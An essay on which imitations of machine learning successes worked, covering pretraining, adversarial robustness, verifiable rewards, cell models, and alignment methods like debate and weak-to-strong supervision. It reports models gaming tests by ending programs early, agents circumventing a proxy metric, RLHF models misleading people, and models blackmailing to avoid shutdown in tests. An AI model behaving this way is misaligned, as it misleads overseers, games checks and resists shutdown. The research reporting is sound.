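Researchers can also crowd into an approach because it is easy to take up. In the 1980s large numbers of cancer researchers turned to *oncogenes*, genes that can drive a cell towards cancer when they mutate or become overactive. The sociologist Joan Fujimura, in *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988), attributes the speed of this change to a "standardized" package that combined the theory of oncogenes with recombinant DNA technology, the methods for cutting, joining and copying genes.

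The methods and the theory made each other more useful. The methods worked in much the same way in any laboratory, so a group that had spent years on viruses or tumour-causing chemicals could learn them without giving up its subject. The theory gave the group a reason to use them to look for the genes involved in its own kind of cancer. Laboratories that had begun with different questions could then compare and combine their results. By contrast, Delbrück offered physicists a fungus that was slow to study genetically, and few biologists who worked on other organisms could use the findings.

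Fujimura's account explains why researchers joined but leaves open whether they were right to, because a package can spread in this way whether or not its theory is true. Later work showed that oncogenes explained only part of cancer, and researchers also had to study genes that normally restrain tumours and genes that repair DNA. But the approach also led to tests that did not depend on researchers' enthusiasm, such as whether a drug based on it helped patients. In chronic myeloid leukaemia, two chromosomes exchange pieces and create an overactive form of a gene called *ABL*. Chemists developed imatinib, a drug that blocks the protein this gene makes. US regulators approved it in 2001, and a disease that had usually been fatal within several years became one that most patients can live with for decades.

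## Which imitations of machine learning's successes have worked?

Machine learning researchers can usually test a borrowed method by giving it and another method the same task and comparing their scores. Citation counts cannot show whether the method works. Three of the field's successes have attracted many imitators: the ImageNet image-recognition contest and two programs from the company DeepMind, AlphaGo (which plays the board game Go) and AlphaFold (which predicts the shapes of proteins). Imitations in language, mathematics and programming worked extremely well. One in cell biology performed worse than simple addition, and one in computer security produced better and better scores on a problem that may have little to do with real attacks.

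### What ImageNet, AlphaGo and AlphaFold had

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs that people sorted into over 20,000 categories. From 2010 its creators ran a yearly contest on part of it, about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) report in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that more than fifty institutions took part. Everyone trained on the same images, and a computer marked every entry on the same held-out test set. An entry got an image wrong if the right label was not among its five best guesses. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winning error rates as 28.2 per cent in 2010, 16.4 per cent in 2012 and 2.25 per cent in 2017. The 2012 winner was AlexNet, which drew many researchers into deep learning. A trained person gets about 5 per cent wrong, so the organisers retired the classification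 contest.

AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, relied on a simulator as well as a dataset. Go has short, exact rules, so a computer can play any number of games against itself and work out who won each one. AlphaGo first learned to imitate strong human players and then improved through self-play. Its successor AlphaGo Zero, which some alignment researchers later took as a model, learned without human games. Djajadikerta's *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes how a third program, AlphaZero, started with only the rules of chess and reached a superhuman level within a day.

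A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and finding one shape in the laboratory can take months or years. By 2020 biologists had put about 170,000 of these shapes into a public database, which AlphaFold learned from. Since 1994 a contest called CASP has also given them a fair test of predictions. It asks teams to predict shapes that experimenters have measured but not yet published, and scores the predictions from 0 to 100 by how closely they match. Checking a prediction takes little extra work because the experimenters have already done the slow measurements. In 2020 the second version of AlphaFold had a median score of 92.4, and the organisers regard a score of about 90 as comparable with an experiment.

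### From images to language

Researchers soon found a second use for ImageNet. The early layers of a network trained on it detect edges, and later layers detect patterns, parts and whole objects. Most of these features are useful for other image tasks, so an engineer with only a few hundred X-rays could take a network already trained on ImageNet and adjust it using the X-rays. The initial training is called *pretraining*, and the adjustment is called *fine-tuning*.

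In his 2018 essay for The Gradient, *NLP's ImageNet moment has arrived*, the language researcher Sebastian Ruder asked what could do for text what ImageNet had done for images. Language researchers at the time usually pretrained only the first layer of a network, which turns words into numbers. Ruder compared this to starting an image model with only the ability to detect edges. He wanted a pretraining task that had millions of examples and was representative of language as a whole.

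One candidate was a dataset of 570,000 sentence pairs, which people had labelled according to whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. But the people who wrote the contradictions had often just added a negative word. A model could get about 67 per cent of the answers right without looking at the first sentence. Ruder preferred the task of predicting the next word. To continue "The service was poor, but the food was", a model has to learn some grammar, something about restaurants and that "but" signals a contrast. The correct answer is also already in the text, so nobody has to label it.

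Earlier attempts to fine-tune language models had mostly failed. Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, argued that the idea was sound but people did not know how to carry it out. The networks memorised small datasets and forgot what they had learned in pretraining. Howard and Ruder pretrained a network on 103 million words of Wikipedia, continued on text of the kind they wanted to classify, such as film reviews, and only then trained it to classify. In this last stage they first adjusted only the top layer, then added the lower layers one at a time. They also adjusted each layer 2.6 times more slowly than the one above it, so the general knowledge in the lower layers changed least.

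The method beat the best earlier results on all six datasets and cut the error rate by 18 to 24 per cent on most of them. On film reviews, errors fell from 5.9 to 4.6 per cent. With 100 labelled reviews, it did as well as a network trained from scratch on 1,000. Adding 50,000 unlabelled reviews let it match a network trained from scratch on 10,000 labelled ones.

Other groups had similar results the same year, and today's large language models still begin by learning to predict the next piece of text. This imitation of ImageNet left out much of the original, including the human labels and the annual contest. It kept a broad task that a network can do well only by learning things that many other tasks need, which is what had made ImageNet useful outside the contest.

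### Robustness to small changes

Other researchers copied the contest itself. In 2013 a group that included Ian Goodfellow found that they could make an image classifier mistake one object for another by changing the picture too slightly for a person to notice. To compare defences against such *adversarial examples*, researchers had to specify what an attacker may do, and most settled on a *norm-bounded* attack, in which the attacker may change each colour value in a picture by at most a limit ε. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, ε is usually 8/255 of the full range. Each pixel's red, green and blue values run from 0 to 255, so the attacker may raise or lower each value by at most 8.

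Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defender's problem as

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where x is a picture, y its correct label, δ the attacker's change, θ the network's parameters and L the loss, a measure of how wrong the network is. The attacker looks for the worst change to each picture, and the defender looks for the parameters that do best on average against those changes. In practice the defender trains the network on attacked pictures. A program works out whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss, moves all of them a little in the harmful direction, trims any that have gone past the limit, and repeats.

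The early scores were unreliable because finding the worst possible change is computationally very hard, and a weak attack makes any defence look strong. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) counted 18 proposed defences that later attacks had shown to be weaker than reported. In response, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) created *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that runs the same four attacks, together called AutoAttack, on every model and counts a picture as safe only if all four fail. It also excludes defences that behave randomly or block the attacker's calculations, because these often hide a weakness without removing it.

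Scores rose once the rules were fixed. Mądry and colleagues had reported that their model was 46 per cent accurate under attack on CIFAR-10, and the leaderboard puts it at 44 per cent. The best entry reached 67 per cent in 2021. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reported a best score of 71 per cent two years later. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined 98 models from the leaderboard, and the best of them, from 2024, scored 75 per cent.

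Bunzel complains that papers on robustness rarely give the obvious baseline, the accuracy of an ordinary model when nobody is attacking. On unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, the best ordinary model is 99.5 per cent accurate and the most robust model is 93.6 per cent accurate, so the robust model makes about thirteen times as many mistakes. Part of this gap comes from differences in design, but robust models were still 7.6 percentage points less accurate on average than ordinary models of the same or a similar design.

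The score also becomes doubtful near the top. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained models of many sizes and used the results to predict that accuracy under attack would level off near 90 per cent, however much computing power anyone used. In a small test, people also scored only about 90 per cent, because roughly a tenth of the attacked pictures no longer looked like what their labels said. A model could therefore be marked wrong for identifying such a picture correctly. Even matching the human score would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations with current methods, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips then available.

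A more basic criticism is that the contest no longer resembled anything attackers do. Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, looked for a real system whose attacker would have to make an unnoticeable change to a given picture, but found none. The usual example was a stop sign altered to fool a driverless car, but a vandal can knock the sign over or cover it with a bag. Somebody who pirates a boxing match has to keep it watchable, but viewers will put up with cropping or a recording of a television screen. The limit also rules out some changes that people can hardly see. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel usually exceeds the limit, because many individual values change by more than 8.

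Later evidence gives this criticism some support. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. It found that the six most studied types of attack could all apply in practice, but that researchers often assume attackers know more about a system than real attackers normally would. In network security, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats an earlier finding that there is no concrete evidence of any real intruder using the gradient calculations these attacks depend on.

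Croce and colleagues reply that resisting small changes is necessary but not sufficient for security, and that robust models are useful for other purposes such as interpretability. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, add that the fixed limit at least let people compare defences, whereas researchers who study attacks on language models can't agree on what counts as success. These are good reasons to study the problem, but they don't show that a higher score makes any real system safer. Researchers still use the same limit and four attacks, as in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), which reports a score of 50 per cent for a low-compute way of training a small network.

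### Answers that a computer can check

A Go program can learn only from whether it won. Developers of language models found the same kind of signal in mathematics and programming, where a computer can compare an answer with the known one, run a program against tests or check a proof. They give a pretrained model a problem and have it write, say, eight solutions. A correct solution scores 1 and a wrong one 0. A common method then subtracts the group's average from each score. If two of the eight are correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct solutions get +0.75 and the others −0.25. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the reasoning in the two correct solutions and less likely to produce the reasoning in the other six.

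If all eight solutions are right, or all are wrong, every score after subtraction is zero and the model learns nothing. The problems therefore have to be ones the model solves only some of the time. A Go program that trains against itself always has an opponent of its own strength, but in mathematics somebody has to supply problems of the right difficulty.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that this training could raise a model's accuracy on an American mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. The training used only automatic rewards, for correct answers and for setting them out in the required format.

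In 2024, DeepMind closely copied its own Go programs when it built AlphaProof, which applied AlphaZero's learning method to Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Mathematicians had written far too few problems in Lean to train on, so DeepMind trained another model to translate about a million from ordinary mathematical English. Together with a program for geometry, AlphaProof solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal.

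By the autumn of 2026, AI was settling questions that mathematicians had failed to answer for decades. The fast Fourier transform, which engineers use to split a signal into its frequencies, takes about n log n steps for n measurements. In November, OpenAI proved that in the standard mathematical model of such calculations, about n√(log n) steps are enough and no method can do better. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (Andreas Maier, December 2026) reports that the result has a proof checked in Lean. In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, December 2026) reports that the main result also has a proof in Lean. No earlier method came close to these results, though we can't tell from them how much of the credit belongs to training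 on checkable answers, since the models also learned from enormous amounts of text.

Programming is less like Go than formal proof is. A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, but tests cover only some of what a program should do. In 2025 OpenAI researchers described a model that had learned during training to pass tests by ending the program before they could run. Many other subjects have no automatic way to check answers. Djajadikerta points out that Hendrik Lorentz's and Einstein's theories at first explained the known facts about light roughly equally well, so a program that scored theories on those facts could not have determined which was better.

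### Predicting how cells respond

After AlphaFold, many biologists hoped that a similar program could predict the behaviour of a whole cell. Human cells have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which make some 200 million pairs, and no laboratory can test the effect of altering every pair. Developers therefore built *foundation models*, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. They pretrained these models on measurements of gene activity in millions of single cells, a recipe borrowed more from language models than from AlphaFold. The scGPT and scFoundation papers reported that their models could predict the effects of altering genes.

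Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested these two models along with three other foundation models and two other deep learning models, GEARS and CPA. Their first test used an experiment in which biologists had raised the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes in a line of leukaemia cells. The team trained the models on the results for all the single genes and half of the pairs, then had them predict how the other 62 pairs would affect the 1,000 most active genes. They repeated this with five random divisions of the pairs.

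The main baseline was addition. It predicts

ŷ = y_A + y_B − y₀,

where y_A and y_B are the measured activities after altering each gene alone and y₀ is the activity in untouched cells, all on a logarithmic scale. If altering gene A doubles the activity of some third gene and altering gene B triples it, the baseline predicts that altering both will multiply it by six. All seven models had substantially larger errors than this.

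Addition cannot predict the cases that interest biologists most, in which the effect of altering two genes together differs from the sum of their separate effects. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 such interactions among 124,000 combinations of an altered pair and an affected gene. None of the models picked them out better than a baseline that always predicts no change from unaltered cells. For most genes, three of the foundation models predicted nearly the same thing whichever genes the biologists had altered.

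In another test, the models had to predict the effect of altering a gene that they had never seen altered. None consistently beat a simple linear model or the average of all the effects in the training data. A linear model that had learned about the genes from similar experiments on a different type of cell did consistently beat both. Pretraining on data from such experiments helped much more than pretraining on millions of unaltered cells, which helped only a little.

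The team made the comparison carefully, using the datasets on which developers had promoted the models and asking the developers to check the code. But it covered only four datasets, all from laboratory cell lines that may not represent healthy tissue. Others soon reached similar conclusions. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), of the drug company Pfizer, beat the best deep learning models with a simple method in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*. *Systema* compared CPA, GEARS and scGPT with simple averages on ten datasets and found that the averages performed about as well as the models. Altered cells tend to differ from untouched ones in the same general ways, whichever gene is involved, so an average captures much of the effect.

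Defenders of the foundation models have mostly questioned the scoring. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* says that the foundation models do better on the measures used in several newer comparisons, and that "the jury is still out". It sensibly adds that the measure should depend on what a biologist wants the prediction for.

Some later models have done better by changing the training data. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* describes one that learns from experiments on altered cells, and reports that it predicts the results of new experiments better than CPA, GEARS and methods built on scGPT. However, its training data must include the same alteration in some other setting, so its task is easier than predicting the effect of a wholly new one. Simple methods also remain competitive. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats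 Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models*, from 2026, reports the result in its title on four datasets for a related task, predicting how a new group of cells will respond to a stimulus already tested on others.

### What the working copies had in common

The copies that worked had plentiful examples and a clear score that a computer could calculate quickly. These features can't be enough, because the robustness researchers had them too, as did the biologists, who had data from millions of cells. The problem with the cell models was that measurements of undisturbed cells contain little direct evidence of what happens when somebody alters a gene. Text, by contrast, includes examples of most of the things that people want a language model to do.

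A copy can work even if its score, like the limit of 8/255 and unlike a proof checker, does not measure the real goal. Language pretraining did. Hardly anybody wants a machine that guesses the next word of a Wikipedia article, and Ruder himself warned that the task was only a proxy for understanding language. Researchers could tell that pretraining had succeeded because they tested the pretrained models on tasks that other people had set, against the best methods that didn't use pretraining.

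The developers of the cell models also tested them on a separate task, but some of their baselines were too weak. The linear model in scGPT's original evaluation seems to have predicted no change for any gene that was not altered in its training data. A stricter test can reveal flaws in a model that looks excellent on its own score. Djajadikerta describes a model trained on ten million simulated solar systems that predicted the paths of planets very accurately but turned out to have learned no law of gravity.

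Robustness research has lacked such a second test. Its leaderboard shows how often a model withstands an attack that researchers defined. A natural second test would check whether models with higher scores also stop more of the spammers, pirates and fraudsters who attack real systems. That would require records of real attacks, which companies have little reason to publish.

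## Do alignment methods modelled on machine learning face a problem of the same kind?

Alignment researchers have copied several of machine learning's successes. Two methods, amplification and debate, follow the Go programs that improved by playing against themselves. Another, weak-to-strong generalisation, relies on the discovery that a little fine-tuning can bring out what a network learned in pretraining. Safety benchmarks follow the ImageNet contest. The first three are forms of *scalable oversight*, which means supervising AI work that people cannot reliably judge unaided. All of them have produced good results on problems whose answers researchers already knew. But they are meant to help with problems whose answers nobody can check, and Go does not have this difficulty because a computer can always determine who won.

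### Amplification

AlphaGo Zero combines a fast neural network with a slow search. Given a position, the network suggests moves and estimates who will win. The search runs the network about 1,600 times before each move to explore possible continuations, so it chooses better moves than the network would alone. DeepMind therefore trained the network to suggest the moves the search had chosen and to predict the winner of each game. The better network made the search stronger, and the cycle repeated. In DeepMind's published ratings, the finished network scored 3,055 alone and 5,185 with the search. A player rated that far below its opponent should win about one game in 200,000.

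Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued in a 2017 essay, *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, that the same cycle could train a system to answer questions too hard for people. The developer starts with a model that answers simple questions roughly as a person would. A person then breaks a harder question into simple ones, puts each to a copy of the model and combines the replies. Together they are slow but more capable than either alone, so they take the place of the search in AlphaGo Zero. The developer trains the model to give their combined answer in one step, then repeats the process with the improved model. Christiano hoped that if the person and all the copies were trying to help, the combination would be too, so the model could become more capable without acquiring aims of its own.

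*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tested this on five computing problems, with a simple program in place of the person. In one problem, a rule moves each of up to 64 items to a new place, and the model has to work out where an item ends up after the rule is applied, say, 40 times. The program asks the model where the item is after 20 applications, then where an item starting there would be after 20 more. The model learned to solve all five problems without seeing correct answers to the hard questions, and only a little more slowly than models that did see them.

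Ordinary questions are harder to divide. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) had a model summarise short passages of a novel, then summarise groups of those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. People could judge each step without reading the rest. But readers who knew the whole book gave only about 5 per cent of the final summaries six out of seven, roughly the average score for summaries written by people. A detail that explains the ending may look trivial in its own passage, so a summary based on that passage alone may leave it out.

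AlphaGo Zero's search uses the rules of Go to work out exactly which position follows from each move, and the rules also determine who won. If the network overrates some kind of position, the program will lose games from it, and the next round of training will lower the estimate. In amplification, a person's way of dividing up questions has to replace the rules, and it doesn't correct errors in this way. If the person combines the replies badly, the model learns the mistake, and the person relies on that model in the next round. Suppose a question divides into 100 smaller ones and the model gets each right 99 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent and nobody catches them, all 100 answers will be right only 37 per cent of the time. The person could catch random errors by asking the same question in several ways and comparing the replies, but this would help less with a mistake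 that every copy of the model makes.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the risks of advanced AI, objected that Christiano's scheme hides the hard part of the problem in how the copies interact. Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, broadly agrees in *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026). The objection is right about where the difficulty lies, but it does not prove that it cannot be overcome. Companies and courts get reliable work out of fallible people by dividing it up, though they can usually learn from how earlier decisions turned out.

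### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, borrowed self-play more directly. Two copies of a model take turns making short statements for different answers to a question, and a person decides which gave the most useful true information. Training rewards the winner, and the two players are evenly matched, as in self-play for Go. A beginner who cannot tell who is ahead in Go can still watch two experts finish the game and count the score. Irving and his co-authors hoped that a debate would similarly reduce a hard question to one that the judge could answer, because it is harder to lie convincingly than to expose a lie.

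They supported this hope with a result from the theory of computation. Suppose two debaters disagree about the result of a calculation with a million steps, and the judge has time to check only one step. Each debater states what the computer's memory contained halfway through. If they agree, their dispute must arise in the second half, and if not, in the first. They then divide that half in the same way. After twenty rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge checks. Each extra round doubles the length of calculation that a debate can settle. With perfect debaters, a judge with limited time can therefore answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who hears only one adviser can answer questions in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check once supplied, which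 theorists believe is much smaller. The argument belongs to the study of *interactive proofs*, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover. In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that a verifier who may ask random questions can check the answer to any question in PSPACE with just one prover.

In the first experiment, the judge was a program that had learned to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels. It was right 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9 per cent of the time when two debaters, each claiming a different digit, took turns revealing them.

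The theorem assumes that an honest debater can always find the step where its opponent went wrong. Barnes and Christiano (2020) reported in *Debate update* that this assumption often fails. In trials where people debated physics questions, a dishonest debater could give a long argument with a flaw that neither side could find. The honest debater knew the conclusion was false but couldn't say why, which gives a judge little reason to side with them.

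Theorists have partly repaired this. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes rules under which an honest debater can win with modest computing power, even against an opponent with vastly more. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the same three, addresses the hidden flaw. One debater divides a claim into parts, and the other only estimates how probable each part is. The first then picks a probability it considers wrong, and they argue about that. The second debater no longer has to find the flaw, because it can spread its doubt over all the parts. This works only if the answer is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities don't change it. Many mathematical proofs are unstable, since one false step invalidates the whole proof. Ngo calls debate the only approach to scalable oversight with substantial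 theoretical results, although he has not yet seen a major insight among them.

Most experiments with human judges have given the debaters a text that the judge cannot see. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), language models debated questions about short stories. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without a debate, and weaker models acting as judges improved from 48 to 76 per cent. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), both the debaters and the judges were people. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 74 per cent after talking to a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer.

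The hidden text in Khan and colleagues' experiment made the judge's task easier in one respect, because a program confirmed whether each quotation really came from the story. This gave the judge some facts that neither debater could fake. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also tested debate on mathematics, logic and other tasks where the debaters had no secret text but were more capable than the judge. Debate still beat a single adviser, but it did not consistently beat having the weak judge answer alone. The results without a hidden text matter more for alignment, because people will often have the same documents as an advanced AI system and still fail to follow its reasoning.

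The other worry is that debaters win by convincing somebody, whereas Go players win by having more points on the board. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) is somewhat reassuring. Training a model to win debates made its judge about four percentage points more accurate, while similar training of a single adviser gave no such benefit. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models without an opponent to earn people's approval on difficult questions. The models became no better at the tasks, but people accepted their wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points in reading comprehension and 18 in programming. In debate, an opponent's criticism would have to overcome this pressure to mislead, but so far researchers have tested debate mostly on debaters that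 had little or no training in how to win.

### Weak-to-strong generalisation

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), a paper from OpenAI, proposed a way to study the supervision of superhuman systems before any existed. A small model stood in for people and a large model for the superhuman system. The researchers trained the small model on a task, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned the large model on those labels, some of which were wrong. They then tested whether the large model would copy the mistakes or do better than its supervisor. It could plausibly do better, because a pretrained model may already know how to do the task and need the labels only to learn which task somebody wants.

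They scored the result by the *performance gap recovered*,

PGR = (achieved − weak) / (ceiling − weak),

where "weak" is the small model's accuracy, "achieved" is the large model's accuracy after learning from the small one, and "ceiling" is the large model's accuracy after learning from correct labels. If the weak model scores 60 per cent, the ceiling is 80 and the large model achieves 72, the PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A large model that merely matches its supervisor scores 0.

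OpenAI's large models did better than their supervisors on most tasks. The team improved the results on language tasks by training the large model to favour its own confident answers when they contradicted its supervisor's labels. When a model of about GPT-2's level supervised GPT-4, this raised the typical PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. On the task closest to real alignment work, predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, the large models recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

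*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) explains part of the effect. It proves that, for tasks where a model predicts a number and under some simplifying assumptions, the large model's error is lower than its supervisor's by at least the amount the two still disagree after training. The large model therefore gains a lot if it resists the supervisor's wrong labels, but nothing if it reproduces every label. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that the gains are greatest when the two models have learned different things. It also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, which could make one model a poorer supervisor of another.

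Burns and colleagues pointed out two ways their experiment may be easier than the real problem. A large model is trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so it may imitate human errors more easily than a small model's. That writing also includes examples of people doing the test tasks, so the knowledge needed for them was probably easy to bring out. A superhuman system's knowledge of things that no person understands might be much harder to bring out.

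Calculating a PGR requires correct labels, because the ceiling depends on them. The metric is therefore a *proxy task*, a measurable task that stands in for a goal researchers cannot measure directly. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment that showed how well AI systems can now optimise such a number. Two of Anthropic's researchers spent a week tuning known methods on a pair of small models and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of the company's Claude Opus 4.6 model, working mostly on their own for about 800 hours in total, reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

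The agents' best method also scored 0.94 on new mathematics problems and 0.47 on new programming problems. But when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, one of its own much larger models, it found no statistically significant improvement. Some agents had also tried to get around the problem. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics question was usually right, so it ignored the supervisor and told the large model to choose that answer. Anthropic's staff caught this because they knew what the metric was for. Because the agents could be scored against correct labels, their task was much like a game of Go, and they became good at it. They would have no such score if the task were to supervise a system that knows more than anyone who could write the labels.

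### Safety as a set of benchmarks

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has argued since about 2021 that safety research needs benchmarks like the one ImageNet gave computer vision. Machine learning researchers work on problems they can measure. A benchmark makes a vague goal concrete, lets people compare very different methods and reveals improvements too small to notice by eye. It may track the real goal imperfectly, but everybody can see when somebody has done well on it. Hendrycks also wanted safety research to improve safety more than general capability, since developers would pursue capability anyway.

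*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2024) found that many safety benchmarks fail that last condition. It combined dozens of language models' scores on tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reasoning, into a single capability score for each model, then measured how closely each safety benchmark ranked the models in the same order. For TruthfulQA, which asks questions that tempt people into common misconceptions, the correlation was about 0.8. Scores on tests of moral knowledge also correlated closely with capability. A developer could therefore train a larger model, do nothing about safety and announce progress on both kinds of test, which the paper calls *safetywashing*. On some other benchmarks, more capable models were no better at resisting attempts to trick them into harmful answers, and they tended to be more useful to somebody seeking dangerous knowledge.

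TruthfulQA still measures something useful. If a model repeats fewer myths because it knows more, its users hear fewer myths. Ren and colleagues' point is that safety researchers add little by working on a fault that larger models will lose anyway. Their method also depends on which models they compare. A correlation describes existing models, and a new training method could change it.

Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developers' written specifications, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. A sceptic could reply that following a long specification also takes ability, so the better results may reflect ability rather than alignment. To decide between these views, researchers need tests on which a more capable model could easily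 do worse, such as whether it discloses a shortcut it could have hidden.

A benchmark can also mislead when developers train on it. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's attempts to stop this. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 in three invented situations that tempted it to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime, and it misbehaved 22 per cent of the time on average. The obvious remedy was to generate thousands of similar temptations and train the model on examples of an AI resisting them.

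| Further training | Approximate amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, while explaining the ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| The same with reasons, more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advising users on their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

Training on examples of good behaviour helped surprisingly little, even though the examples closely resembled the test. Examples that also gave reasons for the behaviour helped far more. In the most efficient training set, a user faces a dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice, with no temptations for the AI itself. Most of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's *constitution*, a document setting out how the company wants Claude to behave and why. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per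 cent.

The scores on these three situations could not show which model behaved better in general. Anthropic also uses automated audits, which look for bad behaviour in many other settings. Training on temptations like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in the audits. The model trained on advice did better in the audits, with about a twenty-eighth as much data as the largest set of temptations. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training on cases like the test is risky, because it makes bad behaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such training and hardly ever blackmailed anybody in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

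Research on adversarial examples lacked this kind of second test. The result supports Hendrycks's case for measurement, since without numbers nobody would have noticed that the obvious remedy did so little. The evidence is limited, though, because Anthropic wrote both the tests and the audits and could recognise blackmail. If people could not follow a system's work, an audit would need some other way to tell good conduct from bad.

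### Did alignment take over the wrong concepts?

Each of these methods describes alignment in terms that machine learning researchers already use, such as tasks, labels, rewards and scores. Ngo (2026) argues in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* that this was a mistake. An *ontology* here is the set of concepts a field uses to describe its subject. In the 2010s, machine learning researchers assumed that designers would give an AI its goals by writing a reward function, so even the idea of telling it what to do in plain English did not fit their ontology. Neither did *situational awareness*, a model's knowledge that it is an AI being trained or tested. Both ideas later proved useful for describing language models, and the wider field adopted them.

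In the meantime, by Ngo's account, alignment researchers wasted years translating their ideas for sceptics and sometimes confused themselves. He gives the example of *goal misgeneralisation*, where a system learns a goal that fits its training but isn't the one intended. The name implies that there was one correct way to extend the training examples and the system missed it. Ngo thinks the deeper problem is that nobody has defined that correct way. He counts one of his own papers among the mistakes. He also thinks the weak-to-strong work was unpromising from the start because it stayed within machine learning's concepts. A commenter replied that its designers chose those terms so that machine learning researchers could contribute, but conceded that this "didn't pan out".

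Ngo made a broader criticism of *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) in a series of retrospectives that began in August 2026. In RLHF, people compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the first model to score well on those predictions. Christiano, Irving and others presented it as a first step towards amplification and debate. OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. RLHF then became a great commercial success and helped to make ChatGPT popular. But Ngo writes that, "to a first approximation", the methods it was supposed to lead to "never came". Companies instead handed more and more of the judging to AI models. He expects that current work on oversight will produce useful training data for today's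 systems but won't reliably supervise much more capable ones.

Ngo is not confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world. But he complains that people who set out to advance alignment faster than capability did the reverse, and rarely admitted it. He would rather researchers look for simple theories of how goals and agents work, and he acknowledges that this is now his own field.

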